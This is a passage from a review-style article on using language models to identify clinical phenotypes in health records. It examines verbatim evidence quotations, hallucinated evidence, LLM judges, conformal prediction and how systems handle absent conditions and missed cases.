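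The all-five rule makes the models' copying look less accurate than it was. If errors were independent, a pass rate of 30.3% for sets of five would mean that about 79% of single quotations passed, because 0.79^5 is about 0.30, though about one in five would still have failed. These models are also much weaker than most of those in the guideline study, so the difference between the two studies may be due as much to the models as to the notes.

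Shortening the input helped a lot. Li and colleagues trained a separate component to pick out the passages that best predicted the outcome, and the language model had to quote only from those. Pass rates rose to 85.7% and 83.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, and to 75.2% and 73.1% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Letting software do the copying

In another design, software copies the quotes from the note. It numbers the note's sentences, the model returns the numbers of the relevant ones, and the software inserts their text. For the invented birth note, the model would return "2" and the clinician would see "EBL 700 mL." This prevents the model from introducing copying errors, since it doesn't write the quoted text. The model could return a number that doesn't exist, but a program can always detect and reject it.

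Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, built a system like this for a competition on answering questions from hospital notes. Google's Gemma 3 27B selected the sentences and drafted a template for the answer, and the software inserted the sentences into the template. Errors were still possible, because the model wrote the text around the sentences and could misdescribe them. The model also often rewrote the finished answer to meet the competition's 75-word limit, so the text was no longer verbatim.

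A model can also select the wrong sentences from the note. All the sentences the system cited were in the note, but annotators had marked only 48.1% of them as essential. The system found 56.8% of the essential sentences. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports 83.8% precision and 71.1% recall in the next year's competition, on the different task of matching an answer to the sentences in the note that support it.

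A model that must cite whole sentences can't cut a qualification such as "with first delivery", as it could when quoting freely. But the method depends on finding where sentences begin and end. Many notes are lists and fragments with little punctuation, so a "sentence" may be half a page of diagnoses and vaccinations.

### Invented evidence in an early study

Radiologists encountered that problem in *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023), an early test of whether language models could find evidence in electronic health records (EHRs). The researchers imagined a radiologist who sees a scan from the emergency department, suspects a diagnosis and has no time to read the patient's old notes. For each note, they asked the model whether the patient had the condition or was at risk of it. If the answer was yes, they used a second prompt to request the evidence.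 They tested Flan-T5 XXL, which the haemorrhage study also used, and Mistral-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters.

The model mostly summarized the evidence in its own words, so a text search couldn't check it. Instead, three radiologists checked it by hand for 16 pairs of a patient and a suspected diagnosis. The software highlighted sentences in the note that resembled the evidence, and if those didn't match, the radiologist read the whole note. The evaluation took about 16 hours of their time.

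On average, the radiologists judged that 9.4% of Flan-T5's evidence and 4.9% of Mistral's was not in the notes. Some of this made-up evidence was convincing. For a patient with suspected demyelination, the loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres, Flan-T5's output included numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, which are typical symptoms but were not in the record. For another patient, Mistral's output included a made-up history of the condition the radiologist was considering.

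The comparison method retrieved the 20 sentences closest in meaning to a list of risk factors, so it couldn't invent anything. But on notes from one Boston hospital, the radiologists found its output useful only 39.7% of the time, compared with 48.4% for Flan-T5 and 59.0% for Mistral. They complained that useful facts were mixed with irrelevant neighbouring text. In the demyelination case, though, one radiologist preferred the retrieved sentences because they included pathology results showing that the patient probably had a brain tumour instead. The language models had been asked only for evidence in favour of the suspected diagnosis.

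Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence could be used to tell real evidence from invented evidence. They measured confidence by the normalised likelihood of the output, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.9 for both models. This is a strong result, but at the reported rates it is based on perhaps two dozen pieces of invented evidence, and the researchers didn't set a cut-off and test it on new patients. For verbatim quotations, a text search takes less computation and is more reliable. Confidence could be more useful for free-text rationales, where it might help a clinician decide which statements to check first.

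Both models are now very old, so the two percentages are little guide to how current systems perform. The findings about prompt wording may have held up better.

### Does asking for evidence change the decision?

Ahsan and colleagues used two prompts because a single one had failed. They paired each of 40 notes with a condition that, according to the diagnosis codes, the patient did not have, so the right answer was always "No". When one prompt asked for the answer and the reason together, Flan-T5 said "No" on 3 of the 40 notes (7.5%) and Mistral on about 11 (27.9%). When the first prompt asked only the yes/no question, both models said "No" on all 40.

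The reasons given for wrong answers were often absurd. Mistral answered that a patient was at risk of air inside the skull because staff had used ice packs and a fan to bring down a fever. Flan-T5 was prompted to think step by step, so it wrote its reasons before its answer, and a paragraph about possible risks makes "yes" a more natural ending. This order can't fully explain Mistral's errors if it answered first, as its prompt suggested. Asking for an explanation may itself have biased the answer, or the difference may have come from other changes in wording, since the separate question also listed "Yes" and "No" as choices.

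The two-prompt method scored perfectly on those 40 notes, but it was less accurate on 200 others where radiologists had found evidence for a diagnosis. Flan-T5 recognised 70.0% and Mistral 58.2%. The researchers didn't report the same figure for the single prompt, which might have missed less. When they tried a prompt that asked for evidence, or "N/A" if there was none, the models mostly answered "N/A". So the wording of a request for evidence could make these models more likely to say there was some or more likely to say there was none.

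*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) is a much better test of newer models. The researchers gave three commercial models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear". One prompt asked for only the label, and the other also asked for one verbatim quotation. The researchers ran each prompt three times per trial and accepted a quotation only if it matched the abstract exactly after normalising whitespace. They then used other runs of the same three models to judge whether each quotation supported its label.

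| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, label and quotation | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Runs with a usable label, label only | 86.2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Runs with a usable label, label and quotation | 84.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Agreement between runs (kappa), label only | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.905 |
| Agreement between runs (kappa), label and quotation | 0.967 | 0.829 | 0.928 |
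| Runs with an exact quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Labels whose quotation the judges accepted | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |

Accuracy fell for all three models when they had to quote evidence, but only Claude's drop, 12 fewer correct trials out of 200, was statistically significant (p = 0.009). More frequent "unclear" answers explain little of that drop, since Claude's macro-F1 on the trials it did classify also fell, from 0.828 to 0.777. GPT-5.2 and Gemini classified fewer trials and did slightly better on them, with macro-F1 rising from 0.910 to 0.916 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.933 to 0.945 for Gemini.

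One possible reason for Claude's decline is that the quotation had to be a single unbroken passage. The models' most common error was to label a trial "metastatic" when it admitted both groups, and an abstract may mention the two groups in different places. Windisch and colleagues suggest that their strict rule may have hurt some models this way. Many phenotypes would have the same problem. In the invented birth note, the haemorrhage rule needs both the type of delivery and the blood loss, which are in separate sentences. A prompt that allows several short quotations would avoid this, and software could still check each one.

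The share of runs with an exact quotation understates how accurately the models copied, because it counts runs in which the model gave no quotation. Of the quotations they gave, about 99% were exact for GPT-5.2, 97% for Gemini and 96% for Claude. Gemini's choice of passage was less stable than its label. Its quotations for the same trial shared on average 66% of their distinct words from one run to another, compared with about 90% for the other two models. Gemini was also the most accurate model, but the judges accepted its quotations least often, so a model with more accurate labels doesn't necessarily give better evidence.

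Abstracts are easier to quote than clinical notes. They are short, edited and written in full sentences, whereas a patient's record may contain years of abbreviations, typing errors and repeated text. The same models would probably misquote notes more often.

In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026), GPT-5.4 read real hospital discharge summaries and chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Murin used three prompts that differed only in phrasing and layout, one of which told the model to quote the relevant passages before filling in its answers. The model's choices with that prompt differed from its choices with the other two on 11.9% and 11.3% of the notes. The other two differed from each other on 11.6%, so quoting first changed the decision about as much as switching between the other two prompts did. All three prompts asked for some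 evidence, and Murin had no reference standard, so the experiment can't show whether asking for evidence makes decisions better or worse.

Asking for evidence can therefore change the label. The effect was drastic in the small models of 2023, but in the newer ones it was a few percentage points, about the same as from rephrasing the prompt. A hospital that has validated a label-only prompt would need to score it again after adding a quotation field. It could instead keep the original prompt and ask for the quotation afterwards, as Ahsan and colleagues did. This leaves the label unchanged, but the model would then be looking for support for a label it had already given, so the quotation could not have contributed to it.

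## Does the quotation support the decision?

A quotation can match the note word for word and still be no reason to accept the label.

### How a genuine quotation fails

Four of the examples below come from the multiple sclerosis study by Hier and colleagues. The last comes from *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), a system that looks for warning signs of colorectal cancer in the notes of adults under 50. The family-history example is invented.

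| Failure | Phenotype | Quotation | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Ataxia | "No ataxia" | The note rules the finding out |
| Past illness read as current | Psychiatric symptoms | "Depression in past" | The definition asks about now |
| Another person's illness | Colorectal cancer | "Colon cancer at 52" | The patient's mother had it |
| Diagnosis inferred from a drug | Spasticity (stiff muscles) | "Baclofen prescribed" | The quotation names a treatment and no finding |
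| Weak indirect sign | Psychiatric symptoms | "On waiting list for therapist" | It gives no symptom, and could mean a physical therapist |
| Wrong finding | Abdominal pain | "bright red blood per rectum" | This is rectal bleeding |

A clinician can immediately reject "No ataxia" as evidence of ataxia. The family-history quotation is more dangerous because the heading that shows it describes a relative may be a line above the words the model copied.

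Rule-based algorithms targeted some of these failures long before language models. NegEx, from 2001, looked for negated findings, and ConText extended it in 2009 to cover when the finding occurred and who had it. Their rules can't decide whether baclofen is good evidence of spasticity, because that depends on medical knowledge and on the phenotype's definition. In the haemorrhage study, for example, the written rules explicitly allowed a drug to count as evidence of the cause.

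Many notes also contradict themselves because a template fills a symptom checklist with denials, even when the clinician's own account describes one of those symptoms. Hooman and colleagues told their model to trust the account over the checklist. With this instruction, recall rose from 0.715 to 0.755, but precision fell from 0.706 to 0.625 because the model produced more false alarms.

Sometimes a quotation supports only part of a claim. In the guideline experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a judge model found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 75.6%. In one example, Opus 5 recommended aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended aspirin without giving a starting week. When a model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read for support for the remaining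 claims, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%. Most of the unsupported details were therefore in the source, but Opus 5 had quoted too little of it. A phenotyping model makes the same mistake if it quotes "EBL 700 mL" and leaves out the type of delivery.

### The multiple sclerosis study

For their May 2026 study, Hier and colleagues drew 100 notes at random from 4,617 multiple sclerosis progress notes at the University of Illinois Hospital, all longer than 600 words. The scores below are averages over the 17 phenotypes.

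| Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior neurologist | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.734 | 0.921 | 0.801 |
| Pre-medical student | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.599 | 0.852 | 0.690 |

GPT-5.2 missed 22 phenotypes and had 83 apparent false positives, which were most common in broad categories. For instance, it found pain in 42 notes, while the student found it in 26 and the neurologist in 27.

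The researchers read GPT-5.2's evidence for those 83 along with the surrounding text and found no clear hallucinations. In 16 cases the note negated the symptom or said it had resolved. Another 12 rested on weak indirect signs, 6 on past illness and 4 on a drug. The researchers thought the other 45 were probably right. One of these cited "spastic paraparesis", a stiff weakness of both legs, as evidence of weakness and spasticity, and the phrase clearly supports both.

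Accepting those 45 would raise GPT-5.2's pooled precision from 76% to 89%. The model marked 345 phenotypes as present across all the notes, and 262 of them matched the reference standard. Hier and colleagues were right to leave their published scores unchanged, because this second review had several weaknesses.

The reviewers saw the model's quotation and knew that it had marked the phenotype as present, which could easily have made them more willing to agree. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in notes drafted by AI scribes, has a similar problem. Its two raters rejected only one of the 46 items they reviewed, and the paper concedes that they may have gone along with the model's flags. But it also cites a software vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If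 people miss that much, a quotation might help reviewers see what they would otherwise overlook.

*Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparent false positives from a model that labelled biomedical passages, and attributed 17.3% of them to gaps in the reference labels, compared with 54% in the multiple sclerosis study. The tasks differ too much for this difference to show that the neurologists were lenient. A better test would be to mix the 83 quotations with quotations for labels known to be wrong, and have a neurologist who had not labelled the notes judge them all without knowing which came from the model's disputed decisions.

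The comparison with human annotators also has two problems. The neurologist had the final say on disputed labels, so the reference standard probably favours the neurologist's labels and inflates the neurologist's score. Where both annotators made the same mistake, it became part of the standard, so neither lost a point, but a model that gave the correct label did. This makes both annotators look better relative to GPT-5.2.

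The sample also had few examples of the rare phenotypes. The neurologist marked tremor in four notes and hyperreflexia (overactive reflexes) in five, so a single error can change the score for either one a lot. Each phenotype counts equally in the average. All the notes came from one hospital system.

The researchers reviewed evidence only where GPT-5.2 disagreed with the reference standard, so they didn't assess it for the 262 positives that matched. Some of those could have had the right label and a useless quotation. The study therefore doesn't show how often GPT-5.2's evidence supports its decisions overall.

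### Using a second model as the judge

Reading every quotation takes time, so some systems use another language model to judge whether the evidence is good enough. That model receives the label, the quotation, the definition and often the whole note.

In Hooman and colleagues' system, Llama 3.1 8B first looks for six symptoms and a family history of colorectal cancer, and gives evidence for each one it finds. Software then checks whether the evidence is in the note. Next, the same model judges whether the passage affirms the finding, concerns this patient, fits the timing and describes the right symptom. If a label fails, the model proposes a correction, and the checks run again for up to five rounds. Cases that are still unresolved, 1.5% of the total, go to a person.

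The researchers tested the checks on 4,033 decisions labelled by one clinician. Precision rose from 0.764 to 0.849, which corresponds to a fall in false positives from about 153 to about 88. Recall barely changed (0.705 to 0.702). The checks changed 98 labels from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong. Almost all of the benefit came from abdominal pain, rectal pain and rectal bleeding. For diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss together, the checks corrected 7 labels and introduced 15 errors.

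It first flagged 367 decisions, 222 of them because the judge decided that the evidence didn't support the finding. Far fewer failed because the evidence was missing from the note or matched it poorly. Hooman and colleagues conclude that real text attached to the wrong claim is a more common error than fabrication. Their conclusion is plausible, but the count comes from the judge, and nobody checked its 222 verdicts one by one. A simpler system that used ConText's rules had almost the same precision, 0.846, though its recall was only 0.613.

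The weak signs that mislead the first model can also mislead a judge. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator on whether 300 generated texts disclosed a diagnosis. When the judge cited only symptoms as evidence, it was right in 3 of 18 cases. The other 15 cases made up most of its 19 false positives.

Some qualities seem especially hard for judges to assess. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three judge models and two clinicians rated answers about rare diseases. Their scores correlated at 0.34 to 0.39 for precision about timing, but only at about 0.12 for completeness. The study suggests that judges recognise features visible in the text, such as a stated age range, but overlook the absence of details a specialist would expect. It recommends judge models for screening, not for final validation.

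In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that a first judge had accepted. Where a second judge disagreed, 3 of 11 claims were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 in a random sample. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to make disagreement between the judges a sensible trigger for human review.

### Checking 919,783 notes

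*A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction* (Mahbub, Dams and colleagues, 2026) used 919,783 notes on 178,467 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, far too many notes for people to check. Llama 3.1 8B searched them for diagnoses of substance use disorder in 11 categories, from alcohol to inhalants, and returned text 622,551 times.

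Two lightweight filters came first. The first kept an extraction only if it contained a term such as "disorder", "abuse" or the name of a substance, and no term from a second list that included "history", "denies", "rule out" and "treat". The second compared the extraction with passages of the same length in the note, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and rejected it if no passage was similar enough. This second filter caught diagnoses that the model had produced from nearly empty notes, such as "consult completed".

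Together the filters removed 14.59% of the extractions, and the phrase lists accounted for about nine-tenths of the removals. That figure isn't an error rate, because the filters can also remove correct extractions. For example, the lists would reject "opioid use disorder, treated with Suboxone" because it contains "treat". The researchers don't report how many correct extractions were lost. They chose strict rules because a false diagnosis of addiction can stigmatise a patient and lead to the wrong care.

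The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, assessed only the remaining extractions that had no matching ICD code, which came from 80,006 notes. It did not contribute to that 14.59%. This focused the checking on doubtful cases, but left bad quotations unexamined when the patient had a matching code. When the judge disagreed with Llama, it was usually because Llama had treated template text or a patient's account of past illness as a diagnosis, or had inferred a diagnosis from a phrase like "heavy drinker".

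A clinical psychologist reviewed 100 of these notes. On the extractions without a matching code, the psychologist and the judge agreed 87.67% of the time, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.80. AC1 resembles Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If the two readers answer "correct" in a share π of cases on average, AC1 puts chance agreement at

2π(1 − π).

For kappa, chance agreement is π² + (1 − π)² when both readers say "correct" with the same frequency, π. With π = 0.9, chance agreement is 0.82 for kappa and 0.18 for AC1. Mahbub and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be low when most answers are the same. The choice matters here because their figures imply a kappa of about 0.68, if the judge and the psychologist said "correct" about equally often.

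Llama also scored slightly higher against the judge's answers than against the psychologist's, with an F1 of 0.82 versus 0.78 on the 100 notes. But the judge sometimes wrongly rejected "stimulant use disorder" as evidence of an amphetamine disorder even though the note named the drug elsewhere.

The researchers also tested how well the extracted text predicted which patients would attend specialist addiction care over the next three months. It did better than diagnosis codes, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.76. This suggests that many of the extractions contained real clinical information, although some of the advantage may come from details the codes lack, such as severity. The result doesn't show that any particular passage justified its label.

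### What conformal prediction guarantees

Judges and extraction models can both produce confidence scores, but someone still has to decide which scores are high enough. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using past cases with known answers.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 extractions that reviewers have marked right or wrong, and it wants no more than 10% of the accepted ones to be wrong. It sorts them by the model's confidence, highest first. The top 600 contain 30 errors (5%), the top 800 contain 80 (10%), and all 1,000 contain 180 (18%). The hospital sets the cut-off just below the 800th. Software then accepts new extractions that score above it and sends the rest to a person. A more cautious hospital would set the cut-off slightly higher, in case the 1,000 examples happened to be easier than usual.

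In *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 10,000 visits at 898 American practices. A language model extracted medical terms from the notes, a judge model verified them, and the conformal step determined which to accept. The method guarantees that the expected proportion of errors among accepted extractions will stay below a level chosen in advance.

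This guarantee applies only to the average error rate. Suppose the hospital accepts 1,000 extractions, of which 950 are common diagnoses with 70 errors and 50 are rare ones with 30 errors. The overall error rate is the guaranteed 10%, but 60% of the rare diagnoses are wrong, so the guarantee doesn't protect a clinician looking at one of them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) state that the guarantees in *CARE*, which uses conformal methods to flag errors in medical summaries, don't hold for individual documents or subgroups.

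The new notes must also come from the same population as the old ones. Formally, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A new note template or a different mix of patients can violate this condition.

The guarantee also depends on what the labels mean. If a judge model decided which past extractions were correct, the guarantee limits disagreement with that judge, even where the judge is wrong. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, report that the earlier study validated its thresholds against expert consensus. In their own work on drug labels, they used GPT-5-mini as the judge. If reviewers score only the diagnosis, the guarantee doesn't cover the quotation. To cover quotations too, a hospital would need people to judge whether each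 quotation supported the diagnosis.

Shrestha and Kim also tested the method on 100 chest X-ray reports that physicians had annotated. With a limit of 10% errors, the software rejected 19.6% of the extractions from Llama 4 Maverick and 59.3% of those from GPT-4.1. The two models were similarly accurate, but GPT-4.1's confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With a limit of 5%, the software rejected everything. Even at 10%, precision on the test data was 0.870 for Llama and 0.876 for GPT-4.1, short of the promised 0.90. This may be partly because their published formula sets the cut-off from the raw error rate in the calibration data, with no margin for chance.

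With separate cut-offs for each type of finding, the software rejected every finding that the models had labelled as uncertain. Radiologists often express such findings with phrases like "cannot exclude". A genuine quotation can easily mislead in these cases, so sending all of them to a person seems reasonable, though expensive.

### Quotations that few people checked

*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) collected supporting evidence but did little to validate it. The study followed 108 patients taking the drug trofinetide for Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder of brain development. The system searched 26,763 notes for 18 phenotypes, including diarrhoea, seizures and poor sleep.

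The "dual" models were both Claude Opus 4.6, with one prompt written for an expert in clinical text and another for a medical specialist. A note counted as positive only if both answered yes. Requiring agreement can remove some errors, but two copies of one model may well misread the same sentence in the same way.

One positive note was enough to mark a patient as having the phenotype for a six-month period, so a small error rate per note could produce a larger one per patient. If each of 10 notes had an independent 2% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

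Only diarrhoea had a full reference standard, with 183 labelled patient-periods. The best prompt had a precision of 0.714 and a recall of 0.638, but the researchers had selected it on those same 183 patient-periods. For each of the other 17 phenotypes, clinicians reviewed three positive calls and three negative ones. They agreed with 92 of the 102 calls, including 44 of the 51 positives. Nine phenotypes had perfect agreement, but each had only six calls, so the 95% confidence interval for agreement on each one extends down to about 54%.

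The clinicians judged the decisions, not the evidence passages. The paper says the passages were "spot-checked but not systematically validated", and it doesn't report how many were in the notes or how many supported the answer. The evidence also didn't help explain the errors on diarrhoea. The researchers sorted all 29 by a rule based on which notes fell in which period, without rereading the notes, and they acknowledge that this can't distinguish a misread note from evidence in the wrong period.

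Most of the 10 disagreements on the other phenotypes arose because the model treated a mention of past illness as a current problem. A reviewer who read the evidence passages in context could have looked for that mistake directly.

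## How can anyone check a decision that a condition is absent?

One passage can be enough to show that a patient has a phenotype, but a reader usually needs the whole record to show that the patient doesn't, because any note might contradict that decision. So when a model answers "absent", it often has nothing to quote, and a clinician has no obvious place to start checking.

Researchers have the same problem. Hier and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.2's apparent false positives but not its 22 false negatives, because the model gave no evidence for phenotypes it hadn't found. Alsentzer and colleagues couldn't even count false negatives, because they checked only summaries that their haemorrhage rule had marked positive.

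### "No" and "not mentioned"

Some notes state that a finding is absent. "No transfusion required" is good evidence that a patient had no transfusion, and a clinician can check it like any other quotation. But the invented birth note from earlier doesn't mention transfusion, so a model can only report that there is no mention of it.

Clinical records leave a diagnosis unmentioned much more often than they explicitly rule it out. *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2019) describes data from a 2008 competition on obesity and 15 related conditions. One task covered only what the records explicitly stated, and its training labels were 3,208 "present", 87 "absent", 39 "questionable" and 8,296 "unmentioned". A second task required a judgement about the patient and had no "unmentioned" option, and it had 7,362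 "absent" labels. Nearly all of those must have been based on the record not mentioning the condition. Symptoms are probably ruled out explicitly more often, because many note templates include a checklist of denials.

The absence of a condition from a patient's notes is stronger evidence that the patient doesn't have it when clinicians record that condition reliably. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and clinicians mention it for 95% of them and for nobody else. Then about 0.6% of the patients whose notes don't mention the condition have it. If clinicians mention it for only half of the patients who have it, the figure is 5.3%. Few surgeons would leave out a hysterectomy, but a summary of a hip operation could easily omit mild depression. A model could then interpret the summary correctly and still wrongly conclude that the patient doesn't have depression.

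A model can distinguish a condition that the note denies from one it does not mention, if the prompt allows both answers. Murin gave GPT-5.4 models three possible answers for 17 items in discharge summaries: "yes", "no" if the note explicitly denied the item, and "not documented" if the note did not mention it. The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for one model size and 0.68 for the other. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The answers mostly agreed across prompts on which findings were present, but not on whether the note denied the others or left them out.

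Clearer instructions can probably help. One of the prompts had, for example, produced "no" on cognitive impairment where the others produced "not documented". An automated procedure rewrote that prompt before that comparison, and the disagreements it targeted fell from 547 to 75. A hospital could also require a quotation for every "no" and have software change the answer to "not mentioned" if the quotation isn't in the note.

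### Two ways to miss a passage

Many patients have hundreds of notes, which may be too long or too expensive for a model to read in full. A common solution is retrieval, in which software first searches the record for relevant passages and the model reads only those.

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, point out that this creates two ways to miss something. The search can fail to return a passage, or the model can receive it and leave it out of the answer. These losses compound, so if the search finds the decisive passage for 90% of patients with the phenotype, and the model recognises it in 90% of those cases, the system identifies only 81% of the patients.

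The first kind of miss is harder to repair. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* explains that the model can reject an irrelevant passage but can't recover one it never received. Even punctuation can matter, so a search for "Lesch-Nyhan syndrome" might skip a note that says "lesch nyhan". The paper's system therefore adds synonyms from a medical vocabulary and GPT-4 before searching.

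Roberts and colleagues argue that links to the source text let clinicians check false claims, but that nothing comparable exists for omissions. All eight clinicians they interviewed for a separate study raised concerns about invented facts, but none had seriously considered omissions until the interviewer asked about them.

### An early design for pulmonary hypertension

Thompson, Vidmar and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Zero-Shot Disease Phenotyping*, applied retrieval to whole patient records. They wanted to find pulmonary hypertension, abnormally high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Their system had three steps:

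1. Software cut every note into snippets of 2,048 tokens and kept those that matched a physician's list of search patterns. The list covered names and abbreviations of the disease, and indirect signs such as an enlarged pulmonary artery.
2. Google's PaLM 2 read each snippet separately and answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", with evidence. The prompt told it to count a history of the disease as "yes" and a possible case as "no".
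3. The system combined the answers. In the simplest version, one "yes" was enough to mark the patient as positive.

With that version, a clinician can trace a positive decision to a single snippet, such as "h/o pulm htn" in an example on Thompson and colleagues' poster. A negative decision means that no snippet produced a "yes". The patient may not have the condition, but the model may also have misclassified a snippet or given an uncertain answer, or the search patterns may have missed the relevant note.

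Two physicians reviewed the charts of 299 patients, and the researchers kept 199 of these patients (76 with the disease) for the final test. A rule that another physician had built from diagnosis codes and drugs had an F1 of 0.62. Three versions of the language-model system scored between 0.72 and 0.75, and the researchers report that these versions found about twice as many confirmed patients as the rule did. The rule used only coded data, so some of the improvement may have come from access to the notes rather than from the language model. A keyword rule applied to the same notes would have been a fairer comparison.

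The test is little help in measuring missed cases. Thompson and colleagues report only F1, so readers can't tell how many patients the search missed and how many the model missed. They also drew all 299 patients from a group with some sign of the disease in their codes or notes. This was a reasonable way to get enough cases of a rare disease, but it excluded patients whose records showed no recognised sign, the ones a keyword search would be most likely to miss.

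Many false positives came from heart ultrasound and CT reports that raised a suspicion nobody had confirmed, so the researchers filtered out those reports or told the model to ignore them. A clinician who reads "absent" in such a system needs to know that this text was left out.

### What newer systems leave out

Newer models can read far more text, but they still omit a lot. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to hospital. The 68 patients had a median of 400 notes. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked them.

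The main measure was fact recall, the share of the facts in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.78, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest when given as many recent notes as it could fit. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers agreed with the record, so leaving out facts was a much bigger problem than inventing them.

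The researchers compared five ways of supplying the record. The table shows how average fact recall changed on two kinds of harder question.

| What the model received | Answer needs several encounters | Some evidence is over 180,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| Recent notes, up to the model's limit | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Recent notes, up to 180,000 tokens | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Results of a keyword search | −0.14 | No significant change |
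| Results of a search by meaning | −0.13 | No significant change |
| Results of searches the model ran itself | −0.20 | No significant change |

Recent notes are a poor basis for deciding that a patient has never had a condition. In one case, GPT-5.4 couldn't find the plan for a patient's first episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, because the input only had room for more recent notes. Searching the record solved the problem of reaching old notes, but it did worse when the answer had to combine information from several encounters.

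These figures probably overstate how often the same systems would get a phenotype wrong. The median reference answer contained five facts, and a yes/no decision may need only one of them. Some apparent omissions also reflected disagreement about what the question required. When Cahoon and colleagues scored answers to 100 of the questions against the most favourable of several valid references, recall rose by 0.12 on average.

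*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) also reports that more history didn't necessarily improve clinical reasoning, and that searching generally did better while using much less text. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) also found that searching did better overall, except on questions about changes over time. But only 4 of the 185 long-record questions in their comparison asked about missing or negative information, far too few to show which method is better at establishing that a condition is absent.

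### A log of the search

When the notes contain no passage to quote, a system can record where it looked. This invented log is for a patient marked as not having pulmonary hypertension.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Notes in the record | 412, from March 2011 to October 2026 |
| Notes searched | 398 |
| Notes not searched | 14 scanned letters with no readable text |
| Search terms | "pulmonary hypertension", "pulm HTN", "elevated RVSP" and 20 others |
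| Passages found | 9, in 6 notes |
| Model's answers | 0 "yes", 1 "no" (with a quotation), 8 "not mentioned" |

A clinician who knows the scanned letters came from a lung clinic would open them before trusting the result. A clinician could also notice a missing abbreviation in the search terms. The log can't show whether the model read the nine passages correctly, but checking nine passages takes much less time than checking 412 notes.

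The types of note searched also matter. Telephone calls made up 22.7% of the notes that Palacios and colleagues retrieved for their study of Rett syndrome, but only 3.9% of the snippets in the pulmonary hypertension study. A search limited to discharge summaries would miss all of these calls. Even a complete search can't find information that nobody recorded, and Palacios and colleagues attributed about 3 of their 29 errors on diarrhoea to evidence missing from the available notes.

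### Can a second model find the misses?

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find errors in notes written from recorded consultations. Each model received the transcript and scored two versions of the note, one at a time, one of which contained a deliberate error. The models gave the flawed version a lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission (guessing would give 50%).

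The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but they still missed most of the omissions. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the flawed notes with a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and another detected 36.9% with a rate of 6.2%.

Writing a note is a different task from phenotyping, but the result suggests how to use a second model. Asking it whether each note describes pulmonary hypertension gives it something specific to look for, while asking "Did the first model miss anything?" would probably achieve little.

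### How many negatives to review

People can estimate how many cases a system missed by reviewing a random sample of the patients it did not flag. Suppose a system reads the records of 10,000 patients and flags 500. Clinicians check all 500 and confirm 475, so precision is 95%. They then choose 300 of the other 9,500 patients at random, read their complete records, and find no missed cases.

The system may still have missed many patients. If a proportion m of the negatives were wrong, the probability of finding none in a sample of 300 would be about

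(1 − m)^300.

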